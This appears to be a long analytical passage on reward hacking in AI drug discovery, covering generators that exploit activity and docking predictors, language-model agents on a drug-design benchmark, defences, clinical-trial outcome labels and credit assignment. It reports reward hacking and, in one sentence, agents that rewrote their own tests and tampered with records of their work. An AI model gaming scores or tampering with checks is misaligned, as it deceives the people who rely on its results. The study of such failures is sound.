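Researchers who design molecules by computer have studied this problem for longer. Later work still builds on an experiment that Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues reported in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019). They took three public datasets of molecules tested against the proteins EGFR, JAK2 and DRD2, and split each dataset in half. They trained a predictor on one half to estimate whether a molecule was active, and used its score to guide three molecule generators. They also trained two control predictors but did not use them to guide the generators. One was trained on the same half with a different random starting point, and the other was trained on the second half.

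The score that guided the search kept rising, while the two control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. All three predictors should have been about equally good, so a truly active molecule should have scored well on all of them. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the predictor that guided the search.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, dispute that explanation. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close variants of those molecules, and found that the predictors already disagreed on this unoptimised set. For EGFR, the molecules that the guiding predictor scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the predictor trained on the other half of the data. A generator that found only ordinary molecules would therefore have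 produced much the same gap. The datasets were also small, with 667 to 842 molecules each and as few as 40 active ones. When Langevin and colleagues built two new tasks on which the predictors agreed better from the start, the failure did not appear.

This is a good objection, but Langevin and colleagues accept that generators may still exploit errors, and that many of the molecules were unstable or impossible to make. Under either explanation, a high score overstates the chance that a molecule is active. The remedy, however, depends on which explanation is right. A weaker search should help if the generator is exploiting errors, but if the predictors were unreliable to begin with, the developer needs more and better data.

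Both experiments compared predictors with other predictors, because finding out which molecules really worked would have meant making them. A 2023 simulation avoided this problem by treating a neural network's output as the real laboratory result, so its developers could look up the true value of any molecule. They trained ordinary predictors on a small sample, generated molecules that those predictors rated highly, and then checked the true values. Many of the chosen molecules were false positives, even when the predictors had excellent validation scores. The problem is worse when a project has several goals, because no known molecule meets all of them and the predictors have to extrapolate. A neural network is much simpler than biology, but the result shows that predictors with good validation scores on existing molecules can still be wrong about optimised ones.

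The best recent data on docking come from *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 25 tasks. Each task involves designing molecules that dock well to a protein, improving a known molecule, or designing a molecule that docks well to one pocket and poorly to a similar one. The benchmark compared four AI generators, each limited to 1,000 or 3,000 molecules per task. Developers could tune their methods on 11 tasks, and the other 14 served as the final test.

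To check for reward hacking, Simonyan and colleagues inspected the generated molecules by eye and found no strange or chemically implausible structures. They then ran PoseBusters on the 1,335 highest-scoring molecules. This program checks whether a docked molecule sits in the protein in a physically possible way, for example without overlapping it. Only 55.7% passed every check, compared with 77.3% of 308 known molecules from the PoseBusters collection docked with the same software. The pass rate was lowest, at 42.9%, in the tasks that rewarded a difference between two docking scores.

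These results are compatible, because a molecule can look normal and still get its score from an impossible position in the pocket. The visual check was also likely to find little because the benchmark's rules screened out many odd molecules. A design counted as a success only if it met limits on drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, which discourage the long fatty chains that inflate docking scores.

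The gap of about 22 percentage points is too large to be chance, but reward hacking may not explain all of it. The known molecules were docked into protein structures that scientists had determined with those same molecules in place, so the pockets already had the right shape, an advantage the generated molecules lacked. A fairer comparison would dock unoptimised molecules into the benchmark's own proteins.

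Simonyan and colleagues also rescored the molecules with a second docking program, AutoDock Vina. For successful molecules, the correlation between the two programs' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, depending on the generator and the task. They take this as evidence that the generators weren't just exploiting quirks of QuickVina, the benchmark's docking program. But QuickVina is a faster version of AutoDock Vina and scores molecules the same way, so the two probably share most of their errors. The benchmark's developers recommend more advanced simulations to guard against hacking.

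### Do language-model agents exploit their scoring?

The generators in these studies are specialised programs that produce thousands of molecules. *SMDD-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose language models as agents with tools for writing code and analysing structures. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 40.2% of the benchmark's 502 drug-design tasks. Nearly all the tasks it solved involved improving a known molecule.

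Han and colleagues read the agents' working to see why they failed, and report no agent exploiting the scoring. Instead, they describe agents retesting structures that had already failed, proposing the same molecule again under a new name, and making coding errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to taking a shortcut, in a task where it had to find a new molecule with the same binding pattern as an existing one. It submitted a known compound from memory after checking its binding only once. The compound's predicted probability of binding was 0.95, but it failed the task because its contacts with the protein were too different from those of the existing molecule.

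The benchmark's results are weak evidence that agents don't exploit discovery metrics, because the benchmark could hardly have detected it. It treats the outputs of two predictors as correct, Boltz2 for binding and ADMET-AI for properties such as toxicity and absorption. A molecule that scores well because Boltz2 is wrong about it therefore counts as a success. Han and colleagues acknowledge that both predictors are imperfect, but deliberately use them in place of laboratory tests.

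The agents also had little opportunity to exploit the predictors. Each could query Boltz2 eight times and ADMET-AI 15 times per task, compared with thousands of docking runs in PMO-Dock, and none was trained on the results. In the tasks where agents improved a known molecule, the answer had to stay chemically similar to the original, which kept the search close to known chemistry. The predictors ran in a separate environment that the agents' code could not reach, so agents couldn't bypass the query limit. That precaution matters more for agents than for molecule generators. Wang and colleagues list cases in which agents with tool access rewrote the tests meant to check them or tampered with the records of their work.

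### Defences and their limits

*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) lists persistent failures of AI molecular design, including collapse onto a few outputs and scores that diverge from real biology. Developers have several defences, but each addresses only part of the problem.

**Validity gates** reject answers that break a fixed rule. They are easy to run and work well against errors that their designers anticipated. Han and colleagues use many, including limits on molecular weight and a ban on chemical groups that often cause trouble. In a few tasks that asked only for better absorption or safety, they added a minimum for predicted binding, because an agent could otherwise have improved those properties by giving up binding altogether. But gates don't measure the quality of the answers they accept. Owkin's gene table rejects TREG3R, which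 isn't a real gene, but accepts real genes that have nothing to do with the disease.

A KL penalty works well against collapse. Suppose the starting model names CXCR4 in 2% of its proposals and training pushes this to 100%. The choice of target alone then adds log 50, or about 3.9, to the KL term. If the strength of the penalty, β, is 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.39, more than twice the 0.16 by which Owkin's average score rose. An increase from 2% to 10% would lower it by less than 0.01. The model can therefore develop preferences, but a total collapse is heavily penalized. If β were 0.01, the collapse would lower the reward by only 0.04, and a small advantage in the judges' scores could outweigh that.

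The penalty does much less against an error in the score itself. The model that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β)

When β is 0.1, an answer that scores 0.16 higher than another becomes about five times as likely relative to it, whether the difference comes from better biology or a judge's mistake.

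**Limiting the search** to molecules on which the predictors are reliable is a more direct approach. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called DyRAMO and uses it to search for molecules that block EGFR, a common cancer target, resist breakdown in the body and cross cell membranes. A separate predictor estimates each property. DyRAMO measures how similar a new molecule is to the closest molecule in each predictor's training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the similarity falls below a set threshold for any of the three predictors, the reward is 0. Otherwise the reward is a weighted geometric mean of the three predicted properties, so a molecule can't easily make up for one bad property with two good ones. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7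 but an equally weighted geometric mean of only 0.46.

Without the thresholds, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules moved far from the training data and looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With them, the designs contained a ring structure typical of real EGFR drugs, and the method also produced an already approved drug. This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the method can rediscover successful chemistry.

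The thresholds are hard to choose. If they are too strict, no molecule may be similar enough to the training data of all three predictors, and if they are too loose, the reward hacking returns. DyRAMO therefore tries many combinations, and it selected 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane crossing. It scores each combination by multiplying a measure of reliability by the predicted quality of the best molecules, so overrated molecules admitted by a looser threshold can partly offset the loss of reliability. Similarity is also only a rough guide to accuracy, since a small change to a molecule sometimes abolishes its effect. The restriction also makes it harder to find drugs unlike the existing ones, which is one of the main reasons for using AI.

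A control predictor, trained on held-out data, can show when a search has started to exploit the main predictor. Renz and colleagues recommend stopping the search once the control predictor's scores no longer rise. Langevin and colleagues point out that holding out data leaves less to train the main predictor. With only 40 active molecules for EGFR, an even split leaves 20 for each predictor.

The control also needs to make different mistakes from the predictor it checks. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the first overrates a molecule by 2 points, the second will overrate it by 1.6 on average, so the gap between them will be only a fifth of the first predictor's error. AI judges trained on the same papers could have errors this similar. A much better control for a system like Owkin's would be a panel of human experts who rate proposals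 from the original model, the trained model and GPT-5 without knowing which model produced each one. The panel's ratings would still measure expert opinion, and a developer who kept adjusting the system until the panel approved would make those ratings another metric to optimize.

Laboratory confirmation is the strongest of these defences, because an invented gene or an impossible docking position can't produce a working molecule. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* recommends feeding experimental results back into the predictors, which corrects them in the regions the search has reached. To check whether the score is still useful, a team should test some molecules with middling scores as well as the top-scoring ones. If both groups succeed equally often, selecting for the highest scores has stopped helping. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 30% requires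 about 60 molecules in each group. Testing that many is affordable with a simple binding test but very expensive in animal studies.

Laboratory tests are discovery metrics too, and a search can exploit their errors in the same way. Some compounds give a positive signal in many tests without acting on the target, for instance because they are fluorescent or react with almost any protein. Chemists filter out many of these, as Han and colleagues do, but the filters cover only known patterns.

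## What a trial result says about the agent that chose the drug

Human trials are the obvious way to check discovery metrics. A developer who scores an AI agent on a trial result must decide which result counts as success and how much of it to attribute to the agent. Both decisions are hard because a trial tests the target, molecule, dose, patient group and company all at once.

### Five labels for the same drug

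An outcome label is the rule that turns a trial into a score. A developer could base the score on whether the trial finished, whether it met its primary endpoint (the main measure specified in advance), whether the drug moved to the next phase, whether a regulator approved it, or how much patients benefited. Three drugs that companies developed with a lot of computation score very differently on these labels. All three predate current language-model agents, but drugs chosen by an agent would raise the same problems.

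BEN-2293 was an eczema ointment from the London company BenevolentAI, whose software had linked a family of proteins called Trk receptors to itch and inflammation. SGR-2921 was a leukaemia drug from Schrödinger, which is known for simulating the physics of how molecules bind. The drug blocked CDC7, an enzyme that cells use to copy their DNA. Zasocitinib is a psoriasis pill that the biotech company Nimbus designed with Schrödinger and later sold to Takeda. The pill blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays inflammatory signals.

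| Label | BEN-2293 | SGR-2921 | Zasocitinib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Primary endpoint met | Yes, for safety | No result | Yes |
| Moved to the next phase | No | No | Yes |
| Approved | No | No | Decision due in March 2027 |
| Benefit to patients | No clear benefit over a placebo ointment | Early activity, but two treatment-related deaths | Completely clear skin in 35%, against 14% on a rival drug |

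BEN-2293, an eczema ointment, is a success on the first two labels and a failure on the rest. BenevolentAI (2023) announced that it met the trial's primary endpoint, which was safety and tolerability. It missed both secondary endpoints, itch and eczema severity, although the company had made the trial large enough to test them. An agent rewarded for "primary endpoint met" would have received full credit for a treatment that didn't work. A better label is whether the drug met the first efficacy endpoint that the trial had enough patients to test.

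Any measure of benefit also needs a control group. The sponsor's summary in the Health Research Authority's *Safety, Tolerability, PK and Efficacy of BEN2293 in mild-moderate AD* reports that most patients' eczema improved on the ointment BEN-2293, but that the ointment was probably no better than placebo. BEN-2293 would have looked useful if it had been scored only on how much patients' eczema changed during the trial.

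Approval is a much stricter label, but it comes last, so many drugs have no score in the meantime. The US Food and Drug Administration is reviewing zasocitinib and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Until then, a developer who coded the missing approval label as 0 would be penalising one of the best results in the field.

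The size of the benefit preserves the most information, since it distinguishes a drug that barely beats placebo from one that clears the skin. In zasocitinib's Phase III trials against placebo, about 30% of patients on the drug had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, as AJMC (2025) reported. But there is no natural way to compare clear skin with extra months of life for a cancer patient. Health economists convert both into quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by how healthy it is, but the weights are open to dispute. The most practical way to score agents is probably to record the size of the efficacy result against the control group, record safety separately, and leave the score blank where a trial produced no answer.

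### Why trials stop early

Whether a trial was completed is the easiest label to collect, because public registries record it for thousands of trials. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, used this label to test whether language models can forecast trials. Fezzi also sorted the reasons sponsors gave for stopping 434 Phase III cancer trials.

| Recorded reason | Trials | Share |
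|---|---|---|
| Efficacy or futility | 68 | 15.7% |
| Safety or toxicity | 36 | 8.3% |
| Too few patients enrolling (accrual) | 122 | 28.1% |
| Administration, business or funding | 72 | 16.6% |
| Other or unclear | 93 | 21.4% |
| No reason recorded | 43 | 9.9% |

Fewer than a quarter of these stops were attributed to the drug's effects or lack of them. The label also misses some drug failures, because a trial can run to the end and find no benefit. About 82% of the 2,366 trials in Fezzi's dataset were completed, while 55% of drugs get through Phase III in Norstella's figures for all diseases. Fezzi notes that the label measures non-completion rather than drug failure.

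Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked at far more trials in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*. They trained a language model on about 4,500 stopping reasons that people had sorted by hand, then used it to classify 28,561 stopped trials of all phases and diseases. Insufficient enrolment accounted for 36.7% of stops, doubts about efficacy or value for 7.6%, and safety for 3.4%. The efficacy share is about half of Fezzi's, partly because efficacy stops are more common in Phase III. Fezzi also included only trials with posted results, which leaves out most trials that stopped before enrolling anyone.

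The mix of reasons for stopping trials also varies by country. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials*, a study of 312 stopped trials in mainland China, attributes 26.9% to commercial or strategic decisions, 22.4% to futility or lack of efficacy, and only 11.2% to poor recruitment. Ninety of the 312 trials later restarted.

A developer might exclude trials stopped for enrolment or business reasons because those stops seem irrelevant to the drug. In Fezzi's data, excluding them raises the completion rate from 82% to 90%. Counting only explicit efficacy stops as failures raises it to 97%, so the resulting label barely distinguishes one drug from another.

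Those stops can also reflect on the drug. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues were surprised to find that trials stopped for poor enrolment had weaker genetic support for their targets than other trials. Trials stopped because of COVID-19, which had nothing to do with the drug, showed no such pattern. The researchers suspect that some of the stops reflect a general lack of confidence in the treatment, whatever reason the sponsor gave. If doctors doubt a drug, they may not refer patients to its trial, and the registry then records an enrolment problem.

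An enrolment stop should therefore count as weak evidence against the drug, somewhere between a failure and no result. The weight is difficult to set because even human readers disagree about why a trial stopped. Three pairs of annotators in the same study had kappa scores of 0.66, 0.71 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Sponsors also write the reasons given for stopping, so they could deliberately misstate them.

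### What one result says about a drug, and about an agent

Suppose an agent proposes a drug that has a 30% chance of being effective. Even if it is effective, its trial can fail. Assume that the trial has 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), that the developer has an 80% chance of choosing the right dose, and that there is an 85% chance that nobody stops the trial for business reasons. An effective drug's trial then succeeds with probability

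0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.544, or about 54%

An ineffective drug's trial succeeds about 2.5% of the time, the usual allowance for a false positive in the drug's favour. Bayes' rule gives the updated chance that the drug is effective:

after success: (0.30 × 0.544) / (0.30 × 0.544 + 0.70 × 0.025) ≈ 0.90

after failure: (0.30 × 0.456) / (0.30 × 0.456 + 0.70 × 0.975) ≈ 0.17

A successful trial raises the chance that the drug is effective from 30% to 90%, while a failed trial lowers it only to 17%. This is because ineffective drugs almost never succeed in trials, but effective drugs still fail nearly half the time.

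A developer can learn more from a failed trial by knowing how it was run and why it ended. If the trial ran to its planned end, the chance that the drug is effective falls from 30% to about 14%. If the dose was also right, it falls to 8%. If the company stopped the trial for purely financial reasons before anyone saw a result, the chance should stay at 30%. A training set that records all of these cases as "failed" omits these differences.

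The same result is much weaker evidence about the agent than about the drug. Suppose an ordinary agent's drugs are effective 30% of the time and a better agent's drugs 40% of the time. Under the assumptions above, their trials succeed 18% and 23% of the time. If the two kinds of agent are equally common, one success raises the chance that an agent is the better kind from 50% to 56%, and one failure lowers it to 48%.

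Telling the two agents apart with 80% power would take about 950 trials per agent. If a developer could directly observe whether each drug was effective, it would still take about 360 drugs per agent, because good agents propose many bad drugs and bad agents propose some good ones. These numbers depend on the assumed chances, but a handful of trial results is weak evidence of how well an agent chooses drugs.

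### Dividing the credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decision caused a later result. In a drug trial, the main candidates are the choice of target, the design of the molecule, the dose, the choice of patients and how the team ran the trial. An AI agent may have made only one of these decisions, and a bad choice in any of the others can make the drug fail.

Biopsies showed that the BEN-2293 ointment was getting into patients' skin, according to the Health Research Authority summary. Biological markers of the disease improved slightly, but not significantly. Andrew Ryscavage, founder of Brinton Bio, concludes in MedCity News' *The AI Drug Discovery Race Is Heating Up* that the molecule worked as designed and the target was wrong.

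That is the most likely explanation, but absorption into the skin doesn't prove that the drug blocked the Trk receptors there, and the summary includes no direct measurement of blocking. The trial may also have failed because BenevolentAI enrolled patients whose disease was too mild, or treated them too briefly. The company reported that the ointment seemed to help people with eczema on at least 20% of their skin, and that the effect grew over the 28 days. But a company that looks for benefits in ten independent subgroups after a failed trial has about a 40% chance of finding at least one at the usual 5% significance level, even if the drug does nothing.

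Nobody ran the trial that could have settled this. MedCity News reported that BenevolentAI stopped work on the ointment and restructured. In March 2025 the company merged into Osaka Holdings and left the stock exchange, according to its *Result of Extraordinary General Meeting and Delisting from Euronext Amsterdam* (2025).

It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the software. Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D* describes the failure as a blow to the platform that proposed the approach, but notes that another company, Creabilis, had tested an eczema drug against one of the same receptors more than a decade earlier. A model that searches the scientific literature can easily propose a target that someone has already tried.

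The cause of SGR-2921's failure is harder to identify, because the drug seemed to do something useful. Schrödinger tested it in people whose acute myeloid leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, and in some with a related blood disorder. The company reported early signs of activity, but ended development in August 2025 after concluding that the drug had contributed to two deaths. Both patients were taking it alone (Beaney, 2025, *Schrödinger ends development of blood cancer drug after patient deaths*). Schrödinger had originally planned to combine it with other drugs, but judged that this would now be difficult.

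Schrödinger abandoned its CDC7 inhibitor after the drug was linked to two patient deaths, though executives had earlier said that laboratory data pointed to "best-in-class potential" (Fierce Biotech, *Schrödinger abandons CDC7 inhibitor after therapy is linked to 2 patient deaths*). Blocking CDC7 may itself be dangerous, since healthy cells also copy their DNA. The molecule may instead have hit something else in the body. Or the dose may have been too high for patients who were already very ill, since the trial was raising doses step by step to find the limit. An agent that had picked CDC7 as the target would deserve the blame in the first case, and one that had designed the molecule would in the second.

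When a drug succeeds, the dispute is about who gets the credit. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* credits AI with designing zasocitinib, as does a headline on the investment site Stockopedia, *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head trial*. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI can massively increase the number of compounds researchers design and screen.

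The designers' own account, Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, instead describes a large-scale use of FEP+, which simulates the physics of a molecule in its binding site to estimate how a small chemical change will affect binding. FEP+ bases its estimates on physical equations, not on patterns a model has learned from data. The team first targeted the part of TYK2 that does the enzyme's chemical work, which is nearly identical in several related enzymes. It switched to a different part after other researchers published promising data, so one of the most important decisions came from people reading the literature.

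*Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a review, separates AI-discovered drugs, which an AI system designed from scratch, from AI-assisted ones, where AI contributed significantly to improving the molecule. Zasocitinib is at most AI-assisted under these definitions, and only if physics-based simulation counts as AI. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Kazimi (2026), the chief executive of Nimbus, asks whether AI is new or just a more compelling name for methods that companies have used for years. He expects the argument over labels to continue.

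An AI system deserves little credit for the choice of zasocitinib's target, the enzyme TYK2. Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, which blocks the same enzyme, won approval for psoriasis in 2022, as BioPharma Dive reported. Nimbus had started work on TYK2 long before that, but the target was proven by the time Takeda paid for zasocitinib.

The comparison with Sotyktu provides unusually good evidence about the molecule. In a head-to-head trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. Both drugs block TYK2 and were tested in the same trial on patients with the same disease, so neither the target nor the trial team can explain the difference. That leaves the molecule and its dose, whose effects are hard to separate. According to BioPharma Dive, Nimbus argued that its molecule was more selective, so patients could safely take more of it. Nimbus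 tested four doses in 259 patients before Phase III.

If regulators approve zasocitinib in March 2027, it will be the first approved AI-discovered drug under some definitions, but under others it won't count as AI-discovered. Developers can avoid this argument for new drugs by logging, as each decision happens, what the agent proposed, what alternatives it considered, and what people changed. The timing matters because nobody can reliably reconstruct such a log once a drug has become valuable.

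### The candidates that nobody tested

Even a perfect division of credit would cover only the drugs that somebody chose to test. Researchers call this limitation selective labels. If an agent rejects a molecule that would have cured thousands of people, no trial result will show that the rejection was a mistake.

Selection also makes a good metric look bad. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with clinical value across all candidates, but the tested ones all scored well, so their scores have only 40% of the original spread. Selecting the top tenth has about this effect. If r is the original correlation and u is the remaining share of the spread, the correlation among tested candidates is

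r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²) = 0.5 × 0.4 / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.16) ≈ 0.23

When drugs are chosen for testing by their score on a metric, the tested drugs differ less in score than the full set of candidates, while everything else that affects their success varies as much as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. It weakens the correlation between score and success, even though the metric is no worse. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 30 candidates, and detecting one of 0.23 takes about 150. A developer who looks only at tested drugs could therefore easily discard a useful metric.

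Inverting the formula recovers the original correlation of 0.5 only if the company selected candidates on the metric alone. In practice, chemists also use unrecorded judgement. Suppose this judgement is independent of the metric, each has a correlation of 0.5 with clinical value, and the company tests the 10% of candidates with the highest combined score. Among the tested candidates, the metric's correlation with clinical value drops to about 0.14, and the standard correction raises it only to 0.19. Candidates with poor metric scores reached trials only because chemists rated them very highly, so they do better than those scores would predict.

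Publication also selects for successful trials. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite surveys in which 78.3% of trials in the literature reported success, and successful trials are published sooner. An agent that learns from papers sees an even more favourable sample than one that learns from trial registries.

### Recovering some of the missing information

The most reliable remedy is to choose at random among candidates that a company considers about equally good when it can afford to develop only some of them. The expected loss is small. If two candidates differ by 0.2 standard deviations on a metric that has a correlation of 0.3 with clinical value, their expected clinical values differ by only 0.06 standard deviations, so choosing at random loses 0.03 on average compared with picking the higher-scoring one. A company could also randomise between an agent's first choice and its own scientists'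 first choice, which would test directly whether the agent chooses better than they do.

Randomising among near-equals gives no information about candidates that the agent rated poorly, and it would be wrong to give patients a drug that everyone expects to fail. Before human testing, a bad pick costs only money, so laboratories can randomise much more widely. Randomising removes the bias from selection but does not make trials less noisy, so comparing two agents still takes hundreds of results.

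Inverse-probability weighting makes use of uneven chances of selection. Each tested candidate counts for 1 divided by the probability that the company would choose it, so a candidate with a 10% chance stands in for ten. Suppose a company tests half of 100 high-scoring candidates, of which 15 succeed, and a tenth of 100 middling ones, of which one succeeds. The raw success rate is 16 out of 60, or 27%. The weighted estimate for all 200 is

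(15 × 2 + 1 × 10) / 200 = 20%

That one middling success contributes a quarter of the weighted total. If it had failed, the estimate would have been 15%, and a second success would have made it 25%. The method also provides no information about candidates that had no chance of selection, and it requires the company to know the selection probabilities. A lottery supplies these exactly, but an estimate from past decisions will miss the chemists' unrecorded judgement, so without some deliberate randomness the weights may seem more precise than they are.

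Where randomising isn't possible, a developer can compare each programme with others that have the same target or disease, are in the same phase, started at around the same time and belong to companies of similar size. This stops an agent from looking good merely because it works on easy diseases. Matches can be hard to find, though. When Schrödinger dropped SGR-2921, only two other CDC7 drugs were still in active development, according to Oncology Pipeline. One was in a Phase I/II trial in the same kind of leukaemia and the other in a Phase I trial in Japan. If either causes harm similar to SGR-2921's, the target will seem the more likely cause, but if both prove safe, Schrödinger's molecule will. Developers most want help with new targets, but a drug against an entirely new target has no such comparison.

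Scoring the target and the molecule separately is the cheapest improvement, because it mostly requires measurements that a good trial should include anyway. The molecule score would depend on whether the drug reached the right tissue and blocked its target at a dose that patients could tolerate. The target score would depend on whether patients then got better. If the drug never blocked the target, the target score should be left blank, since the trial hasn't tested whether blocking the target helps patients.

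Separate scores also suit drugs that more than one party worked on. Takeda developed REC-4881, and Recursion, an AI drug company, later licensed it because Recursion's software had identified the drug's mechanism as a promising treatment for an inherited condition that causes hundreds of polyps in the bowel. PharmaVoice reported that patients in an early trial had a median 43% reduction in polyps after three months. That result can count toward the software's score for matching the mechanism to the disease, but not for developing the molecule.

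BEN-2293 would get a good score for safety and absorption, an uncertain one for blocking its receptors, and a poor but provisional one for its target. Zasocitinib's molecule would score very highly, but its target score would be almost no evidence about the software.

A target can be dangerous in itself, so using Phase I as the molecule score and Phase II as the target score works poorly for safety. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review, interprets the phases in roughly this way. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that trials were 1.5 times as likely to stop for safety reasons when the target was a gene that people rarely carry in a damaged form, which suggests that the body can't do without it. Cancer trials accounted for most of that pattern. The deaths in SGR-2921's Phase I trial therefore can't simply be attributed to the molecule, and the drug's target score should stay blank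 until the other CDC7 drugs have results.

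## The delay before trial results and the earlier signals used in their place

Even when a developer can clearly attribute a trial result to particular decisions, the result may arrive too late to use. The best-documented example is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). IPF scars the lungs, and patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine's software chose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and generated the molecule, so a clear result from a large trial would be evidence about both decisions.

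### Seven years from target to Phase III

| Date | Event | Years since target choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | Insilico's software ranks TNIK as a priority target for IPF | 0 |
| February 2021 | Insilico nominates the molecule as its candidate | 1.5 |
| November 2021 | First human dose | 2.3 |
| By June 2023 | Phase IIa begins enrolling patients | 3.8 |
| November 2024 | First Phase IIa results | 5.3 |
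| June 2025 | Full Phase IIa results in *Nature Medicine* | 5.8 |
| September 2026 | First Phase III patient | 7.1 |

The early dates come from Insilico Medicine's *A Phase 2 Readout Generates Excitement* (2024). Healthy volunteers in Australia took the first human dose nine months after the nomination, according to a company release on Kyodo News PR Wire. It was a microdose, far too small to treat anyone. Phase I trials followed in New Zealand, with 78 volunteers, and in China, with 48. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in Phase III.

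Early discovery, the part that AI sped up, took 18 months. Insilico says this stage usually takes two and a half to four years, so the software may have saved a year or two. Most of the five and a half years since then have gone to animal studies, human trials and the gaps between them.

Insilico Medicine (2026) expects to enrol 320 Phase III patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. The primary endpoint is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Insilico recruited 71 patients for Phase IIa at 22 sites in nine months. At the same rate per site, Phase III recruitment would take about 19 months, and the last patient would finish around April 2029, almost ten years after the software proposed TNIK.

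### What the first efficacy result was worth

A developer who didn't want to wait until 2029 could have rewarded the software based on the Phase IIa results. That trial randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Its primary endpoint was safety, as in the trial of the eczema ointment BEN-2293, and it met that endpoint. Lung capacity was a secondary measure. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account of the trial, reports that the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL on average (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6).

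The difference is 118.7 mL, a large effect in a disease where existing drugs only slow the decline. But its 95% interval, roughly calculated from the two intervals, is about −10 to 250 mL, so the result is consistent with the drug having no effect on lung capacity. This was also the best result of the three schedules, and the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the true effect.

Of the 18 patients on that schedule, 12 (67%) completed it, compared with 88% of the placebo group, according to *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025). Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver injury or dysfunction, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, an approved IPF drug. All the patients lived in China, and the trial lasted 12 weeks, which is short for a disease that progresses over years.

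The result also changed after the company first announced it. In November 2024 Insilico reported an average loss of 62.3 mL in the placebo group, but by June 2025 the figure was 20.3 mL. The gain on the drug was still 98.4 mL, so the apparent benefit over placebo shrank by about a quarter. *AI Meets IPF* does not mention the earlier number. It includes one analysis that fills in missing measurements and another that leaves out two patients with doubtful starting values, so different handling of such data may explain the change.

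### Rewards for models that no longer run

The companies that make language models replace them much faster than drug developers finish trials. Anthropic shut down the May 2025 version of Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, after about 13 months, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after about 16 months. Four or five models that lasted this long would fit in succession between the choice of TNIK and the first Phase IIa result.

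Training methods such as GRPO make a good answer more likely in the model that gave it, which is of little use once that model has been retired. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, so it could in principle bring an old one back, but few people would want an improved version of a model that is five years out of date. Customers usually couldn't apply the reward themselves. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models, and from 6 January 2027 its customers can't start new training jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform.

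A developer could instead train the current model on the old decision, using software that stores each decision until its reward arrives. This may still teach the current model little, because it might never have made that decision and its mistakes are probably different from the old model's. Its training data may also include reports of the trial.

A company's methods for ranking targets and choosing candidates can outlast the models that apply them. The company may still rank targets by the same kinds of evidence in 2029, even if it has replaced every model that does the ranking. Late trial results are therefore better suited to checking those rankings and selection rules than to training any particular agent.

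### Too few results to compare

Waiting longer would not solve the problem by itself, because few drugs produce results at all. Suppose that 40% of AI-discovered drugs succeed in Phase II, compared with the 28% that Norstella reports for the industry. The number of programmes needed in each group to detect this difference, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.72) / (0.40 − 0.28)² ≈ 240

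That is 480 programmes in total. The earlier figure of nearly 120 is smaller because it uses the industry's 28% success rate as a fixed benchmark. A fair test needs its own comparison group, and chance affects that group's success rate too.

IntuitionLabs describes a cancer-conference count of 117 AI-enabled drugs. Even if all of them completed Phase II, they would provide less than half the number needed for one group. With 60 programmes in each group, a study could reliably detect an improvement only if AI raised the success rate from 28% to about 52%.

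Recording the size of each drug's effect, not just whether it succeeded, would reduce the number of programmes needed. If effects follow a bell curve and success means exceeding a fixed threshold, detecting the same difference between the groups takes about 145 programmes per group instead of 240. But effects in different diseases are hard to put on one scale, and 145 is still far more than anyone has.

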